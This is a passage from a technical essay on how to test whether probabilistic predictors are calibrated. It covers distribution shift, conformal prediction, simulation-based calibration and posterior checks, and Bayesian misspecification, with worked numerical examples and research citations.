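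*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image models and found that some newer designs lost calibration more slowly than older ones as image corruption increased. Larger models were slightly worse calibrated on ordinary images but better calibrated under distribution shift.

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three more recent models were underconfident on ordinary images, and that their calibration error fell as the images got worse. This drop is weak evidence that the models' confidence is reliable, because it can occur when two errors cancel. Suppose a model reports 80% confidence and is right 88% of the time. If corruption lowers its accuracy to 80% and its confidence stays the same, it will look perfectly calibrated. Correcting it on clean images first would raise its confidence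 to 88%, which would be too high for the corrupted images. Something like this happened to EVA, one of the three models, when temperature scaling raised its ECE by 0.034 under the strongest corruption.

When Hekler and colleagues retrained two of the recent models on images of skin lesions, calibration error again rose as accuracy fell. They conclude that the earlier robustness came from training on vast numbers of similar images rather than from the networks' design.

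### Language models on unfamiliar subjects

Several 2026 studies calibrated a language model on one subject and tested it on another. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems to state their confidence before and after reasoning. The confidence before reasoning should match how often the model solves that problem, and the confidence after reasoning should indicate whether the answer it has just given is right. They then tested the confidence after reasoning on GPQA (graduate-level science), TriviaQA (general knowledge) and SimpleQA (obscure facts). The table gives results for their 30-billion-parameter model. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the Brier score of a constant forecast equal to the model's accuracy on that set.

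| Questions | Accuracy | ECE after training for correct answers only | ECE after CALIBER | Brier score after CALIBER | Brier score of a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 82% | 0.162 | 0.022 | 0.115 | 0.150 |
| GPQA | 58% | 0.400 | 0.025 | 0.205 | 0.244 |
| TriviaQA | 57% | 0.418 | 0.111 | 0.170 | 0.245 |
| SimpleQA | 5% | 0.942 | 0.399 | 0.214 | 0.047 |

Much of the improvement carried over, but the remaining error on SimpleQA is very large. The model was right only 5% of the time, and always forecasting 5% would have been far better than using its confidence, although nobody knows that figure in advance for a new subject. On GPQA, a smaller model with 7 billion parameters also did slightly worse than a constant forecast.

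In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern after training a model on easy school science questions. Calibration tends to worsen late in training, so their method penalises the model for moving too far from an earlier, better-calibrated version of itself. This reduced ECE from 0.183 to 0.093 on harder science questions and from 0.254 to 0.125 on common-sense questions. In both studies, the remaining error was largest on the sets where the model was least accurate.

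Calibration can also carry over between languages. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) trained a small model to predict whether a second attempt at a question would give the same answer. When they trained it on one group of languages and applied it to another, its average ECE was 0.076, compared with 0.135 for the language models' own word probabilities. The same comparison showed a large improvement between sets of factual questions (0.157 against 0.290), but only a slight one between two sets of mathematics problems (0.095 against 0.101).

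Temperature scaling can make calibration worse when the temperature is chosen on a different kind of data. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it on multiple-choice questions with four language models in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*. For a Llama model, the ECE was 0.178 without correction, 0.022 with a temperature chosen on similar questions, and 0.251 with one chosen on general question-answering data. The temperature chosen on general data also made calibration worse for one other model, but improved it for the remaining two. All four models are small by current standards, so larger ones may do better.

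### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns any predictor's output into an interval or set with guaranteed coverage. Suppose a network predicts the yield of chemical procedures, and a laboratory has 99 held-out results. The laboratory ranks the network's 99 errors by size and takes the 90th smallest as its margin. For the next procedure, it reports the network's prediction plus or minus that margin.

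The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that reordering the 100 cases wouldn't change the probability of the data. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank, like the outcome in a consistent weather ensemble, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The guarantee holds even for a useless network, but the intervals would be wide. For yes-or-no questions, the method returns a set of answers, and a set containing both means that the method can't exclude either.

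Coverage is an average over cases. Suppose half the laboratory's procedures come from textbooks, with errors spread evenly from 0 to 10 grams, and half from internet forums, with errors spread evenly from 0 to 30 grams. With plenty of held-out data, the margin will be about 24 grams, which covers all the textbook procedures but only 80% of the forum ones. If the next batch is 90% forum procedures, overall coverage falls from 90% to 82%.

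Reweighting the held-out cases to match the new batch can restore coverage to 90% by raising the margin to about 27 grams. Like multicalibration's guarantees for new populations, this works only if the old data include every kind of procedure in the new batch and each kind still behaves as it did. The laboratory must also know the mix of procedures in the new batch.

Online correction doesn't need that relation to stay the same. After each outcome, the laboratory changes the margin m by the rule

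new m = m + η(miss − 0.1),

where miss is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and η sets the size of the steps. Adding up T steps gives

share of misses − 0.1 = (final m − first m)/(ηT).

If errors have an upper limit, m stays bounded, because a very large margin always covers the error and a negative one never does. The right-hand side therefore shrinks towards zero however the data change.

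But online correction needs a steady supply of observed outcomes, and it guarantees coverage only on average over the long run. The laboratory's predictions could cover every routine procedure and miss every explosion, as long as explosions made up no more than 10% of cases. Neither method can guarantee coverage for the first cases after the relation changes, or for questions whose outcomes are never observed.

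### What evaluators must assume

No procedure can certify calibration on new data without an assumption that links the new data to the old. Suppose the new questions lie outside the range of the old ones. The old data are then compatible with a world where the answer to every new question is yes and with one where it is always no. Any procedure gives the same probabilities in both worlds, because the old data are the same. If those probabilities average p, the average forecast is too low by 1 − p in the first world and too high by p in the second. One of these errors must be at least 50 percentage points, so a guarantee of a smaller error would be false in at least one world, however much old data there were.

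The second hospital faces a milder version of the same problem. A patient with the shadow has a 31% chance of pneumonia under one explanation and 63% under the other, and both explanations fit the X-rays equally well. Evaluators can only partly test some of the usual assumptions before new outcomes arrive.

| Assumption | What it justifies | What evaluators can test without new outcomes |
|---|---|---|
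| Old and new cases are exchangeable | Ordinary conformal prediction | Whether the old and new inputs look alike |
| Each input has the same chance of each answer as before | Reweighting the old cases | Whether the old data include every kind of new input |
| Each answer produces the same kinds of input as before | Re-estimating how common each answer is | Whether any mix of the old answers could produce the new inputs |

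If 90% of the second hospital's X-rays showed the shadow, the third assumption would be false, because under it at most 80% would show the shadow even if every patient had pneumonia. A rate of 38% doesn't rule the assumption out, so the hospital needs diagnoses to test it. About thirty diagnosed patients with the shadow would usually be enough to tell whether the chance of pneumonia in such patients is 31% or 63%.

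The scientist AI relies on a broader assumption of this kind, that any mechanism behind a future event already governs something in the past. Evaluators can look for cases where this fails by holding out whole subjects from training, as the language-model studies did. Good results would be a reason to trust the AI's confidence when the subject changes in similar ways, but a change from questions with known answers to questions without them is harder to reproduce in a test.

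### Detecting a shift and abstaining

A predictor that can't be trusted on unfamiliar inputs could refuse to answer them, but only if it can recognise them. Xie and colleagues tested classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten kinds of object, with images from a different collection. For a standard network, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 58% of unfamiliar ones. The best of the six methods they compared accepted 56%. If 50 of 1,000 images were unfamiliar, the standard network would reject about 48 of the 950 familiar images and accept 29 of the 50 unfamiliar ones.

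Abstaining whenever confidence is low has similar limits. It works well when the data haven't changed. Zollo and colleagues found that as their models skipped more of the uncertain questions, their accuracy on the rest rose steadily. But Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on the DNA of ten kinds of bacteria and tested them on a mixture that included sixty other kinds. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were right.

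A detector that examines only inputs will also miss a change in the relation between inputs and answers. If a supplier changes the purity of a chemical without changing its label, the laboratory's written procedures will look the same, but more of them may fail. The laboratory will learn of the change only from the outcomes.

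## How can one tell whether a posterior has been computed correctly?

A predictor that cuts its calculation short can get the posterior wrong even when its data and prior are good. Evaluators look for this kind of error by comparing Q with the exact posterior P_n. This comparison doesn't test whether P_n itself matches the world.

With only two theories, as in the example of Montreal's winters, one can work out P_n by hand. *Simulation-Based Inference* (Deistler, Boelts et al., 2025) describes a slightly harder problem, in which a ball is thrown with a fixed force and one must infer the angle of the throw from the measured distance. Wind and measurement error also affect the result, so the likelihood of a 13-metre throw at a given angle is a sum over every possible wind. That sum is manageable here, but a scientific simulator may have thousands of hidden variables to sum over. Bayes' rule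 then requires a second sum, over every possible setting of the parameters, to make the posterior add up to 1.

Running the simulator is much easier than computing these sums. Deistler and colleagues draw 1,000 angles from the prior, simulate a throw at each, and train a neural network to take a distance and return a distribution over angles. The training loss is the logarithmic score, the average of −ln q(θ | x), where q(θ | x) is the density the network gives to the true angle θ after receiving the distance x. Thiele (2026), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Astrophysics and Cosmology*, shows that with unlimited simulations

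average loss = average KL divergence from the exact posterior to q + a constant.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the difference between two distributions and is zero only when they are the same, so only the exact posterior has the lowest possible loss. Bengio and colleagues require the same property of the Predictor's training objective. But the constant in the loss is usually unknown, so one can't tell from the loss how far the network still is from the exact posterior.

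### Simulation-based calibration

Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, proposed a check that doesn't require the exact posterior:

1. Draw a true value from the prior.
2. Simulate data from that value.
3. Give the data to the inference method and draw, say, 99 samples from the posterior it computes.
4. Count how many samples lie below the true value. This count is the rank, from 0 to 99.
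5. Repeat many times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the method is exact, all 100 ranks are equally likely. This follows from writing the probability of a true value θ and data x in two ways:

prior(θ) × likelihood(x | θ) = P(x) × posterior(θ | x).

Drawing the truth first and then the data gives the same distribution of pairs as drawing the data first and then the truth from the posterior. So if the posterior has been computed correctly, then for any given data the truth is one more draw from the distribution that produced the 99 samples. Thiele explains that if someone mixed the truth in with the samples, no strategy could pick it out better than chance. Departures from a flat histogram mean the same as in weather forecasting. A U shape suggests that the computed posteriors are too narrow.

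Suppose an unknown quantity μ has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and a measurement y equals μ plus normal noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The posterior then has mean y/2 and variance 1/2. The table compares this exact posterior with those produced by two faulty methods.

| Method | Width of 90% interval | Coverage | Truths in the lowest tenth of the computed posterior | Logarithmic score |
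|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 2.33 | 90% | 10% | 1.07 |
| Right mean, half the right standard deviation | 1.16 | 59% | 26% | 1.88 |
| Returns the prior and ignores y | 3.29 | 90% | 10% | 1.42 |

The check needs many true values drawn from the prior, because even exact inference isn't calibrated for each value separately, as *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) points out. In this example, the exact 90% interval contains the truth 90% of the time on average over the prior, but 98% of the time when μ is 0 and 63% of the time when μ is 2.

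Passing the test doesn't show that the model fits the real world, because the test uses the same model to generate the data and to interpret them. If the real measurement noise has variance 4 instead of 1, the exact method will still pass, but its 90% intervals will contain the true value only about 70% of the time. Talts and colleagues therefore recommend separate checks of the model against real data.

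### Methods that ignore the data

The last row of the table shows that a method can ignore the measurement, return the prior, and still have perfectly uniform ranks. Its logarithmic score of 1.42 is worse than the exact posterior's, but evaluators who don't know the best possible score can't tell from that number alone that anything is wrong.

*Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) solves this by ranking a quantity that depends on the data as well as the parameters, and recommends the likelihood. In the normal example, the likelihood of y is higher for values of μ closer to y, so the check compares how often the true value and a sample are closer to y. The true value is closer half the time with the exact posterior, but about 70% of the time with the method that returns the prior.

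In Modrák and colleagues' experiments, checking the likelihood detected a method that ignored all the data within a handful of simulations. It took about 20 simulations to reliably detect a method that ignored one of three measurements. When the method ignored one of 20 measurements, the discrepancy in the likelihood was still small after 1,000 simulations, but checking the likelihood of the ignored measurement alone revealed the error fairly quickly.

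The paper also proves that, for any error in the posterior, some quantity of this kind will expose it. The quantity it constructs is the ratio of the exact density to the computed one, which can't be calculated without the exact posterior, so in practice evaluators must choose quantities by judgement. One of the paper's cases, taken from a discussion among users of the statistical software Stan, had a formula with an exponent that was off by one. The resulting estimates were only slightly biased, so an informal look would probably have missed the mistake. The rank check detected it quickly when applied to the prior density, but slowly when applied to the likelihood.

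Modrák and colleagues extend the check to discrete hypotheses by breaking ties at random. For a yes-or-no statement, uniform ranks then amount to ordinary calibration. A predictor that always returns the prior can therefore pass, just as a forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day is calibrated if it rains on half the days.

### Errors that involve several quantities

A method can get each parameter right separately and still get the relationship between them wrong. Modrák and colleagues tested a method that treated two strongly correlated parameters as independent. Each parameter passed the rank check, and the likelihood was the first quantity to reveal the fault.

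Expected coverage checks all the parameters together. For each simulation, evaluators find the smallest region that holds 90% of the computed posterior, then count how often these regions contain the true parameters. A method that returns the prior passes this check too. Finding the regions becomes impractical with many parameters.

*Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference* (Lemos, Coogan and colleagues, 2023) introduced a check called TARP (tests of accuracy with random points), which needs only samples. For each simulation, evaluators choose a reference point and draw a ball around it that just reaches the true parameter values. They then record the share of posterior samples inside the ball. If the posterior is exact, this share is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1.

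Lemos and colleagues prove that a method is exact if its coverage is right for every way of choosing reference points from the data. In practice, one can test only some of those ways. In one experiment with 500 simulations, a method that returned the prior passed TARP when the reference points were independent of the data and failed when they depended on one of the measurements. In another, TARP detected a bias that Lemos and colleagues had designed to escape the smallest-region check. It also distinguished exact from biased reconstructions of distorted galaxy images with 256 unknowns.

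Random points can miss small errors, so Chen, Bansal and Scott (*CoLT*, 2025) train a network to find, for each set of data, the point where the computed posterior is most wrong. They tested the method by slightly blurring a posterior concentrated along thin branches. It detected the blurring 88% of the time, while a classifier trained to tell true values from computed samples never did. TARP and the ordinary rank check did only a little better than the classifier.

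### Checking the answer to one question

All these checks average over many simulated data sets, so a method whose estimates are too high for some data sets and too low for others can pass. Someone about to act on one posterior needs to know whether the method works for their particular data.

Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) adapt the rank check to this purpose in *Posterior SBC*. They compute a posterior from the real data, draw a "truth" from it, and simulate new data from that truth. They then run the method again on the real and simulated data together and rank the truth among the new samples. By Bayes' rule, the first posterior is the prior for the second calculation, so the ranks should again be uniform. In a model of 50 groups with five measurements each, this check exposed an error. The ordinary check had missed it, even with many simulations, because the faulty region was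 a small part of the prior.

*L-C2ST* (Linhart, Gramfort and Rodrigues, 2023) instead uses a classifier to test the computed posterior at a chosen observation. Thiele warns that such local tests need more simulations than the averaged ones, so they may be impractical when each simulation takes a lot of computation.

### Overconfidence on standard problems

*A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* (Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues, 2021) measured expected coverage on seven problems, including epidemics, queues, predator and prey populations, and gravitational waves. It compared neural networks with older methods that keep the parameter values whose simulations resemble the data. The methods used between 1,024 and 131,072 simulations. Every method was overconfident on at least one problem. More simulations usually helped but didn't guarantee good coverage.

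Methods that concentrate their simulations on one observation tended to do worse, especially with few simulations, although they were designed for that situation. Hermans and colleagues suggest that these methods can reinforce their own mistakes. If the first round wrongly excludes some parameter values, later rounds won't simulate them and so won't produce the data that would correct the mistake.

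Deep ensembles of five networks consistently had higher coverage than single networks, though some were still overconfident. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024) develops two further methods, both of which reduced overconfidence in experiments. One adds a penalty during training that favours conservative posteriors. The other represents uncertainty about the network's own weights, which helps when simulations are scarce.

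Delaunoy prefers underconfidence because at worst it fails to rule out a false theory, while overconfidence can rule out a true one. This reasoning doesn't apply to the scientist AI's guardrail, which compares two estimates. If the correct probabilities of harm are 1% without the answer and 30% with it, an overly cautious predictor might move them towards each other, to 4% and 8%. The rise in log-odds would then be 0.7 instead of 3.7, and a guardrail with a threshold of 1 would release the answer.

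These checks are now routine. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), a software package for this kind of inference, includes rank checks, and *Simulation-Based Inference for Cluster Cosmology with Set-Based Neural Network Architectures* (2026) reports passing both the rank check and TARP with barely noticeable overconfidence. But in August 2026, Jarugula, Nord and colleagues wrote in *Strong Lensing Cosmology with Population-level Calibrated Neural Ratio Estimation* that no such network or later correction yet guarantees a calibrated posterior for real data.

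Jarugula and colleagues combine evidence from 100 galaxies by multiplying a likelihood ratio for each, so small errors can compound. If a network overstated every ratio by 2%, the combined ratio would be about seven times too large. A predictor that combines many pieces of evidence for one statement could accumulate errors in the same way.

### Missed explanations

In Deistler and colleagues' example, a ball can travel 13 metres if launched at a low or a high angle, but not at one in between. A method might find only the low angles. Samplers that explore by small steps are prone to this because, to get from the low angles to the high ones, they must pass through angles that fit the data badly.

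Some training objectives also encourage it. Suppose the exact posterior has two equal peaks, at 35 and 55 degrees, each with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and the method can only return a single bell curve. The table gives the KL divergence in each direction for two possible answers. Lower values are better.

| Computed posterior | Divergence averaged over the exact posterior | Divergence averaged over the computed posterior |
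|---|---|---|
| One of the two peaks | 24.3 | 0.69 |
| One broad curve covering both peaks | 0.94 | 3.7 |

Training on simulated truths, as Deistler and colleagues do, minimises the first kind of divergence. Half the truths come from each peak, so omitting one greatly increases the divergence. The broad curve does better, though it assigns too much probability to angles near 45 degrees. Variational inference, a common way of approximating posteriors, usually minimises the second kind. This measures the fit only where the computed posterior puts its weight, so a posterior that omits one peak can have a divergence of only ln 2, or 0.69. A more flexible network could represent both peaks, but training might still produce only one.

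The ordinary rank check would easily detect a method that always returned low angles, since half the simulated truths would lie above all its samples. Säilynoja and colleagues' version could miss the fault, because it draws its "truths" from the method's first answer, and those would all be low angles too. The ranks would then be uniform, since the method would be doing correct inference for a prior that excludes high angles. Säilynoja and colleagues consider it very unlikely that an error would stay consistent as data are added, but a sampler that always starts near the same explanation could produce such an error.

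The ordinary check can also miss rare explanations. If a theory has a prior probability of one in a thousand, there is about a 37% chance that none of 1,000 simulations will use it. Evaluators can simulate more worlds in which such a theory is true, but only if they have thought of the theory.

### Comparing with an exact answer

When a problem is small enough, evaluators can list every theory, compute the exact posterior and compare it with the method's answer. Causal graphs, in which arrows show which variables affect which, are a convenient case. A generative flow network builds a graph one arrow at a time. It is trained to build each complete graph with probability proportional to the graph's prior times its likelihood. If it trains only on graphs it already tends to build, it may get no signal that it is missing others.

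In 2022, Tristan Deleu, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues tested such a network on problems with five variables, which allow 29,281 possible graphs without loops. The network's probabilities for individual arrows and for longer causal paths closely matched the exact ones.

Matching the probability of each arrow separately would be weak evidence that the whole posterior is correct. If the exact posterior is split evenly between a graph with two arrows and a graph with neither, each arrow has a probability of 50%. A network that treated the arrows as independent would get both probabilities right, but it would give the graph with both arrows 25% instead of 50%.

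Ten variables allow about 4 × 10¹⁸ graphs, too many to list. Evaluators can still compare any two of them, because the sum over all graphs cancels in the ratio of their posterior probabilities. For example, "A causes B" and "B causes A" can fit data collected without intervention equally well. If they also have equal priors, a network that gives one 90% and the other 5% is wrong. This check works only for theories the evaluators can name, so it can't show that the network has found every good explanation.

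### Invented worlds for a general predictor

A predictor over natural-language statements has to answer many kinds of question with one network. *OneFlowSBI* (Nautival, Ju and colleagues, 2026) tests a small version of this with a network that can infer parameters from data, predict data from parameters, or fill in whichever values are missing. Its posteriors were close to calibrated on eight of ten standard problems, slightly overconfident on one and clearly overconfident on the other. The proof that ideal training gives the right answers covers only types of query that appear in training. This restriction resembles the assumption that the scientist AI's training covers the questions it will receive.

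Evaluators could test a predictor on statements by writing a program that invents small worlds, describes them in ordinary language and computes the exact posterior. In one such world, 10% of mines leak, and two villagers report that their village's mine is leaking. Each villager who investigates reports the truth 80% of the time, but there is a 50% chance that the second villager just repeated the first. The reports are communication acts, and whether the mine leaks is a hidden variable.

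| How the predictor treats the second report | Probability that the mine leaks |
|---|---|
| Always independent | 0.64 |
| Always a copy | 0.31 |
| Independent or copied, with equal probability | 0.40 |

The correct answer is 0.40. A predictor that overlooks the possibility of copying will return 0.64, an error of about 1 on the log-odds scale. Evaluators can detect this error from a single question by comparing the predictor's answer with the exact posterior, but would need about thirty such worlds if they compared it with whether the mine leaks. In larger worlds, where nobody can compute the exact posterior, evaluators would still know the truth and could check calibration.

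The worlds would have to include the difficulties the predictor will face in use, such as sources that copy one another and records that several theories explain equally well. They would also have to vary in size, because a predictor that lists the possibilities correctly for a village with two witnesses might miss some for a city with two thousand.

Simulation-based calibration also requires evaluators to draw truths from the prior that the method uses, but a predictor trained on real records already has its own prior about mines and villagers. Stating the village's rules in each question would remove much of this mismatch. The test would then show whether the predictor reasons correctly from stated rules, which is easier than working out the rules from records.

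Evaluators could instead train a new copy of the predictor entirely on invented worlds, drawn from the kind of prior over programs that Bengio and colleagues propose. This would test the training method, including its ability to discover rules. But Hermans and colleagues point out that when a method has to be retrained for each problem, coverage tests measure the quality of the training procedure, not of any particular result. So even if the copy passed, training could still have failed for the predictor in use.

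## What happens when every candidate theory is wrong?

Bayes' rule only compares theories with one another. When all of them are wrong, which statisticians call misspecification, their posterior probabilities still add up to 1, so a correct calculation can give nearly all the probability to one wrong theory. For instance, the Montreal forecaster with only a 5% and a 20% theory settled on 5% when the true rate of rain was 10%.

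### The closest wrong theory

The forecaster settles on 5% because that theory has the smaller Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. For true probabilities P* and a theory T, the divergence is

D(P* ‖ T) = Σ P*(x) × ln(P*(x)/T(x)),

where the sum covers every possible outcome x. This is the theory's expected logarithmic score minus the score that the true probabilities would get. It is 0.021 per record for the 5% theory and 0.037 for the 20% theory. Each record therefore adds 0.016, on average, to the log-odds of the 5% theory, and enough records will outweigh any prior that doesn't rule that theory out.

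Robert Berk proved in 1966 that the posterior concentrates on the closest theories in this sense. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended the result to very flexible sets of theories and showed how fast the posterior concentrates. Its theorem assumes independent records from a fixed source, enough prior probability near the closest theory, and a limit on the complexity of the set. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which the usual condition on the prior isn't enough.

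The closest theory can be good enough. For example, Kleijn and van der Vaart show that someone who wrongly assumes normally distributed errors can still find the right curve through the data. But the theory that is closest overall may be far off on the question that matters. Suppose rain falls on half of all days, a laboratory has an accident on one day in 1,000, and the two are independent. One theory gives rain a 40% chance and is right about accidents. Another is right about rain but gives an accident one chance in a million. Their divergences from the truth are 0.020 and 0.006, so the posterior will settle on the second theory, which understates the risk of an accident a thousandfold.

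Intervals can also be wrong when the estimate is right. If a laboratory assumes half the real standard deviation of its measurements, its 90% intervals will have only 59% coverage, like the narrow posterior in the previous section, and more measurements won't improve that. Assuming twice the real standard deviation gives 99.9% coverage. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) concludes from a later theorem by Kleijn and van der Vaart that coverage can be arbitrarily far from the stated level.

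### Two biased coins

Two equally wrong theories produce a stranger result. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, consider a fair coin and a forecaster with only two theories, that heads come up 40% of the time or 60% of the time. If the theories have equal priors, the log-odds of the 60% theory are

(heads − tails) × ln 1.5.

Suppose a coin is fair, but the only candidate theories are that it lands heads 60% of the time and that it lands heads 40% of the time. Even if the two theories start out equally probable, the posterior usually ends up strongly favouring one of them. In 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100. With 5,050 heads and 4,950 tails, the log-odds are 40.5, or about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1 in favour of the 60% theory. Both theories stay below 95% only if the difference is 6 or less, which becomes rare as the tosses accumulate.

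| Tosses | Chance that one of the theories has a posterior above 95% |
|---|---|
| 100 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 82% |
| 10,000 | 94% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.4% |

Before the first toss, the forecaster gives heads a probability of 50%, which is correct. Updating on 10,000 tosses usually moves the forecast very close to 40% or 60%, which makes it less accurate.

If a coin is fair and two theories put the chance of heads at 42% and 60%, the 42% theory is closer to the truth, and its posterior eventually approaches 100%. Yet Yang and Zhu calculate that after 1,000 tosses, the 60% theory still has a posterior above 99% in 14.8% of cases. This misplaced confidence disappears when both theories err in the same direction, as with 40% and 42%.

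### Evolutionary trees

Biologists have seen this kind of overconfidence when using Bayesian methods to infer from DNA how species are related. Each theory combines a family tree with a model of how DNA changes. Those models simplify reality, so every theory is wrong, including the one with the right tree. The first such calculation gave one tree of great apes a probability of 0.9999 from only 739 DNA positions.

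Yang and Zhu simulated DNA for four species in which some positions changed faster than others, then analysed it as if all positions changed at the same rate. With 10,000 positions, the true evolutionary tree had a posterior probability below 1% in 25.0% of the simulated data sets, and a wrong tree had a probability above 99% in 16.6%.

Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, analysed real data from 13 whale species and the hippopotamus under five models of genetic change. For each model, they listed the evolutionary trees that held 99% of the posterior probability. The simplest model's list had almost no overlap with the other four, so at least some of these confident conclusions must be wrong.

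Yang and Zhu argue that a good method shouldn't be so sensitive to the assumed model. They acknowledge that one could instead blame the user for leaving out the true theory, since Bayes' rule gave the right result for the theories that were included. Who is to blame makes little difference to someone relying on a guardrail.

### When more theories make things worse

The posterior can go wrong even when the candidates include a theory that is good enough for the task. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) fitted curves to points whose true curve was a flat line at zero. About half the points were exactly at the origin, and the rest were scattered around the line. The theories included the flat line and more complicated curves, but all assumed equal scatter everywhere. With 100 points, the posterior gave too much weight to complicated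 curves and predicted badly. When the scatter was equal, the same method worked well.

A mixture of complicated curves can imitate the uneven scatter better than any single theory can, because the curves can agree at the origin and spread out elsewhere. The mixture therefore gets a better logarithmic score than the flat line, even though its average is a worse curve and its predicted errors are too small. Evaluators who looked only at the logarithmic score would miss both problems.

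In a related experiment, the posterior took longer to recover when the set included models with up to 100 variables instead of 50. When one of the models was correct, the extra ones did no harm. The scientist AI's prior covers an unlimited number of theories, so its designers' assumption that at least one is correct is very important. Grünwald and van Ommen admit that their example was "evilly chosen" and say further study is needed to see whether real data behave this way.

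### How to notice the problem

A posterior predictive check draws theories from the posterior, simulates data from them, and compares the results with the real data. In the coin example, a posterior concentrated at 60% produces about 6,000 heads in 10,000 simulated tosses, with a standard deviation of 49. The real count of 5,050 is 19 standard deviations away, so the check clearly fails. Thiele points out that a failed check may mean either that the theories are wrong or that the network computed the posterior badly. The calibration tests in the previous section detect only bad computation.

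In the horsefly analysis from *Posterior simulation-based calibration tests of phylogenetic dating methods*, most estimates passed a calibration test, but trees simulated for a predictive check had slightly different proportions from the inferred ones.

Evaluators have to choose which features of the real and simulated data to compare. Someone who checks only the number of heads in a series of coin flips won't notice that they come in long runs. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025) describes another approach, training a classifier to tell real data from simulated data. If the classifier succeeds, the simulations fail to reproduce some feature of the real data. This method resembles the earlier audits that compared real outcomes with ones simulated from a predictor's forecasts.

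Researchers can also test whether a new observation is unlike anything the theories produce. A network trained on simulations can be confidently wrong about such an observation. *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) gives the example of a network that might systematically underestimate the peak storm surge of a rare Category 5 hurricane. But an observation can resemble the simulations even when every theory is wrong. *Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering* (2025) explains that cosmologists have few observations to test, and a single one within the range of the simulations can't show that the theories are wrong.

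Rare harms are hard to check for the same reason. In the laboratory example, there is a 37% chance of no accident in 1,000 days. If none happens, the theory that gives accidents a one-in-a-million chance would pass every check on those days.

### Remedies and their costs

A tempered posterior gives the data less weight by raising the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η.

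With η = 1 the update is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the prior never changes. Grünwald and van Ommen choose η by testing how well theories drawn one at a time from the posterior predict the next record. They test theories individually because a mixture can predict well even when the theories in it predict badly. For the flat line, this gave an η of about 0.4. The method did far better than ordinary Bayes when the theories were wrong and only slightly worse when one was right.

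Tempering slows learning. With η = 0.01, a forecaster needs 100 times as many tosses to become equally confident, even if one of the theories is true. In large samples, tempering also widens every interval by about the same factor, so it can't correct both an interval that is too narrow and another that is too wide.

Stacking chooses the mixture of theories that predicts best. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, choose weights w_k that maximise the average of

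ln(Σ w_k × p_k(y_i | all the other records)),

where p_k is the probability that theory k gives to record y_i after learning from the others. The weights no longer say how likely each theory is to be true, which is a real loss for a system meant to explain the world. A weighted average also can't represent every truth. *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions* (2018) mentions convolutions, which arise when an outcome is the sum of several independent effects.

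Huggins and Miller recommend computing the posterior on about 100 random resamples of the data and averaging the results. A conclusion that depends on a small accidental excess of heads will change from one resample to another. They prove that, for two equally wrong theories, each theory's average probability approaches 50% if the resamples are much smaller than the original data but not too small. With this method, the lists of trees that different models produced from the whale data typically overlapped by 30% to 50%. The method takes about 100 times as much computation, and the mathematical theory behind it covers only independent records. When one theory is right, the averaged probabilities are slightly too cautious.

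The table applies these methods to a fair coin that has landed heads 5,050 times in 10,000 tosses.

| Method | Weight on the 60% theory | Forecast of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary posterior | nearly 100% | 60% |
| Tempered, η = 0.01 | 60% | 52% |
| Stacking | 52.5% | 50.5% |
| Resampling, 10,000 tosses each | 84% | 57% |
| Resampling, 1,000 tosses each | 62% | 52% |

All three remedies improve the forecast here because the true frequency of heads lies between the two theories' predictions. If heads came up 70% of the time, none of the remedies could forecast more than 60%, and doing better would require a new theory.

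### Theories nobody has thought of

In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that the evidence of their time supported just as well as the ones they accepted. For instance, Darwin proposed that each part of the body sheds particles that collect in the reproductive organs and carry its traits to the offspring. He seems not to have considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both developed from the same inherited material. Stanford concludes that choosing the best available theory is an unreliable way to find fundamental truths, because scientists may not have thought of the true theory.

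Some philosophers reply that the failures of older theories are weak evidence against today's best ones. Michael Devitt argues that scientific methods have improved, and Ludwig Fahrbach points out that most scientific work is recent. Stanford answers that peer review and modern research funding may have made scientists less willing to explore radical alternatives.

Others reply that much of an old theory often survives its replacement. Engineers still use Newton's mechanics to design bridges, although physicists have replaced it as a fundamental theory. I find this reply more useful for judging a predictor, because a missing theory matters only if it would change the forecast. Sometimes it would, as with the ozone layer. Models in the early 1980s predicted slow ozone losses from chlorofluorocarbons, but they left out reactions on the surfaces of polar clouds. In 1985, British scientists reported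 that springtime ozone over Antarctica had already fallen by about a third.

### The catch-all hypothesis

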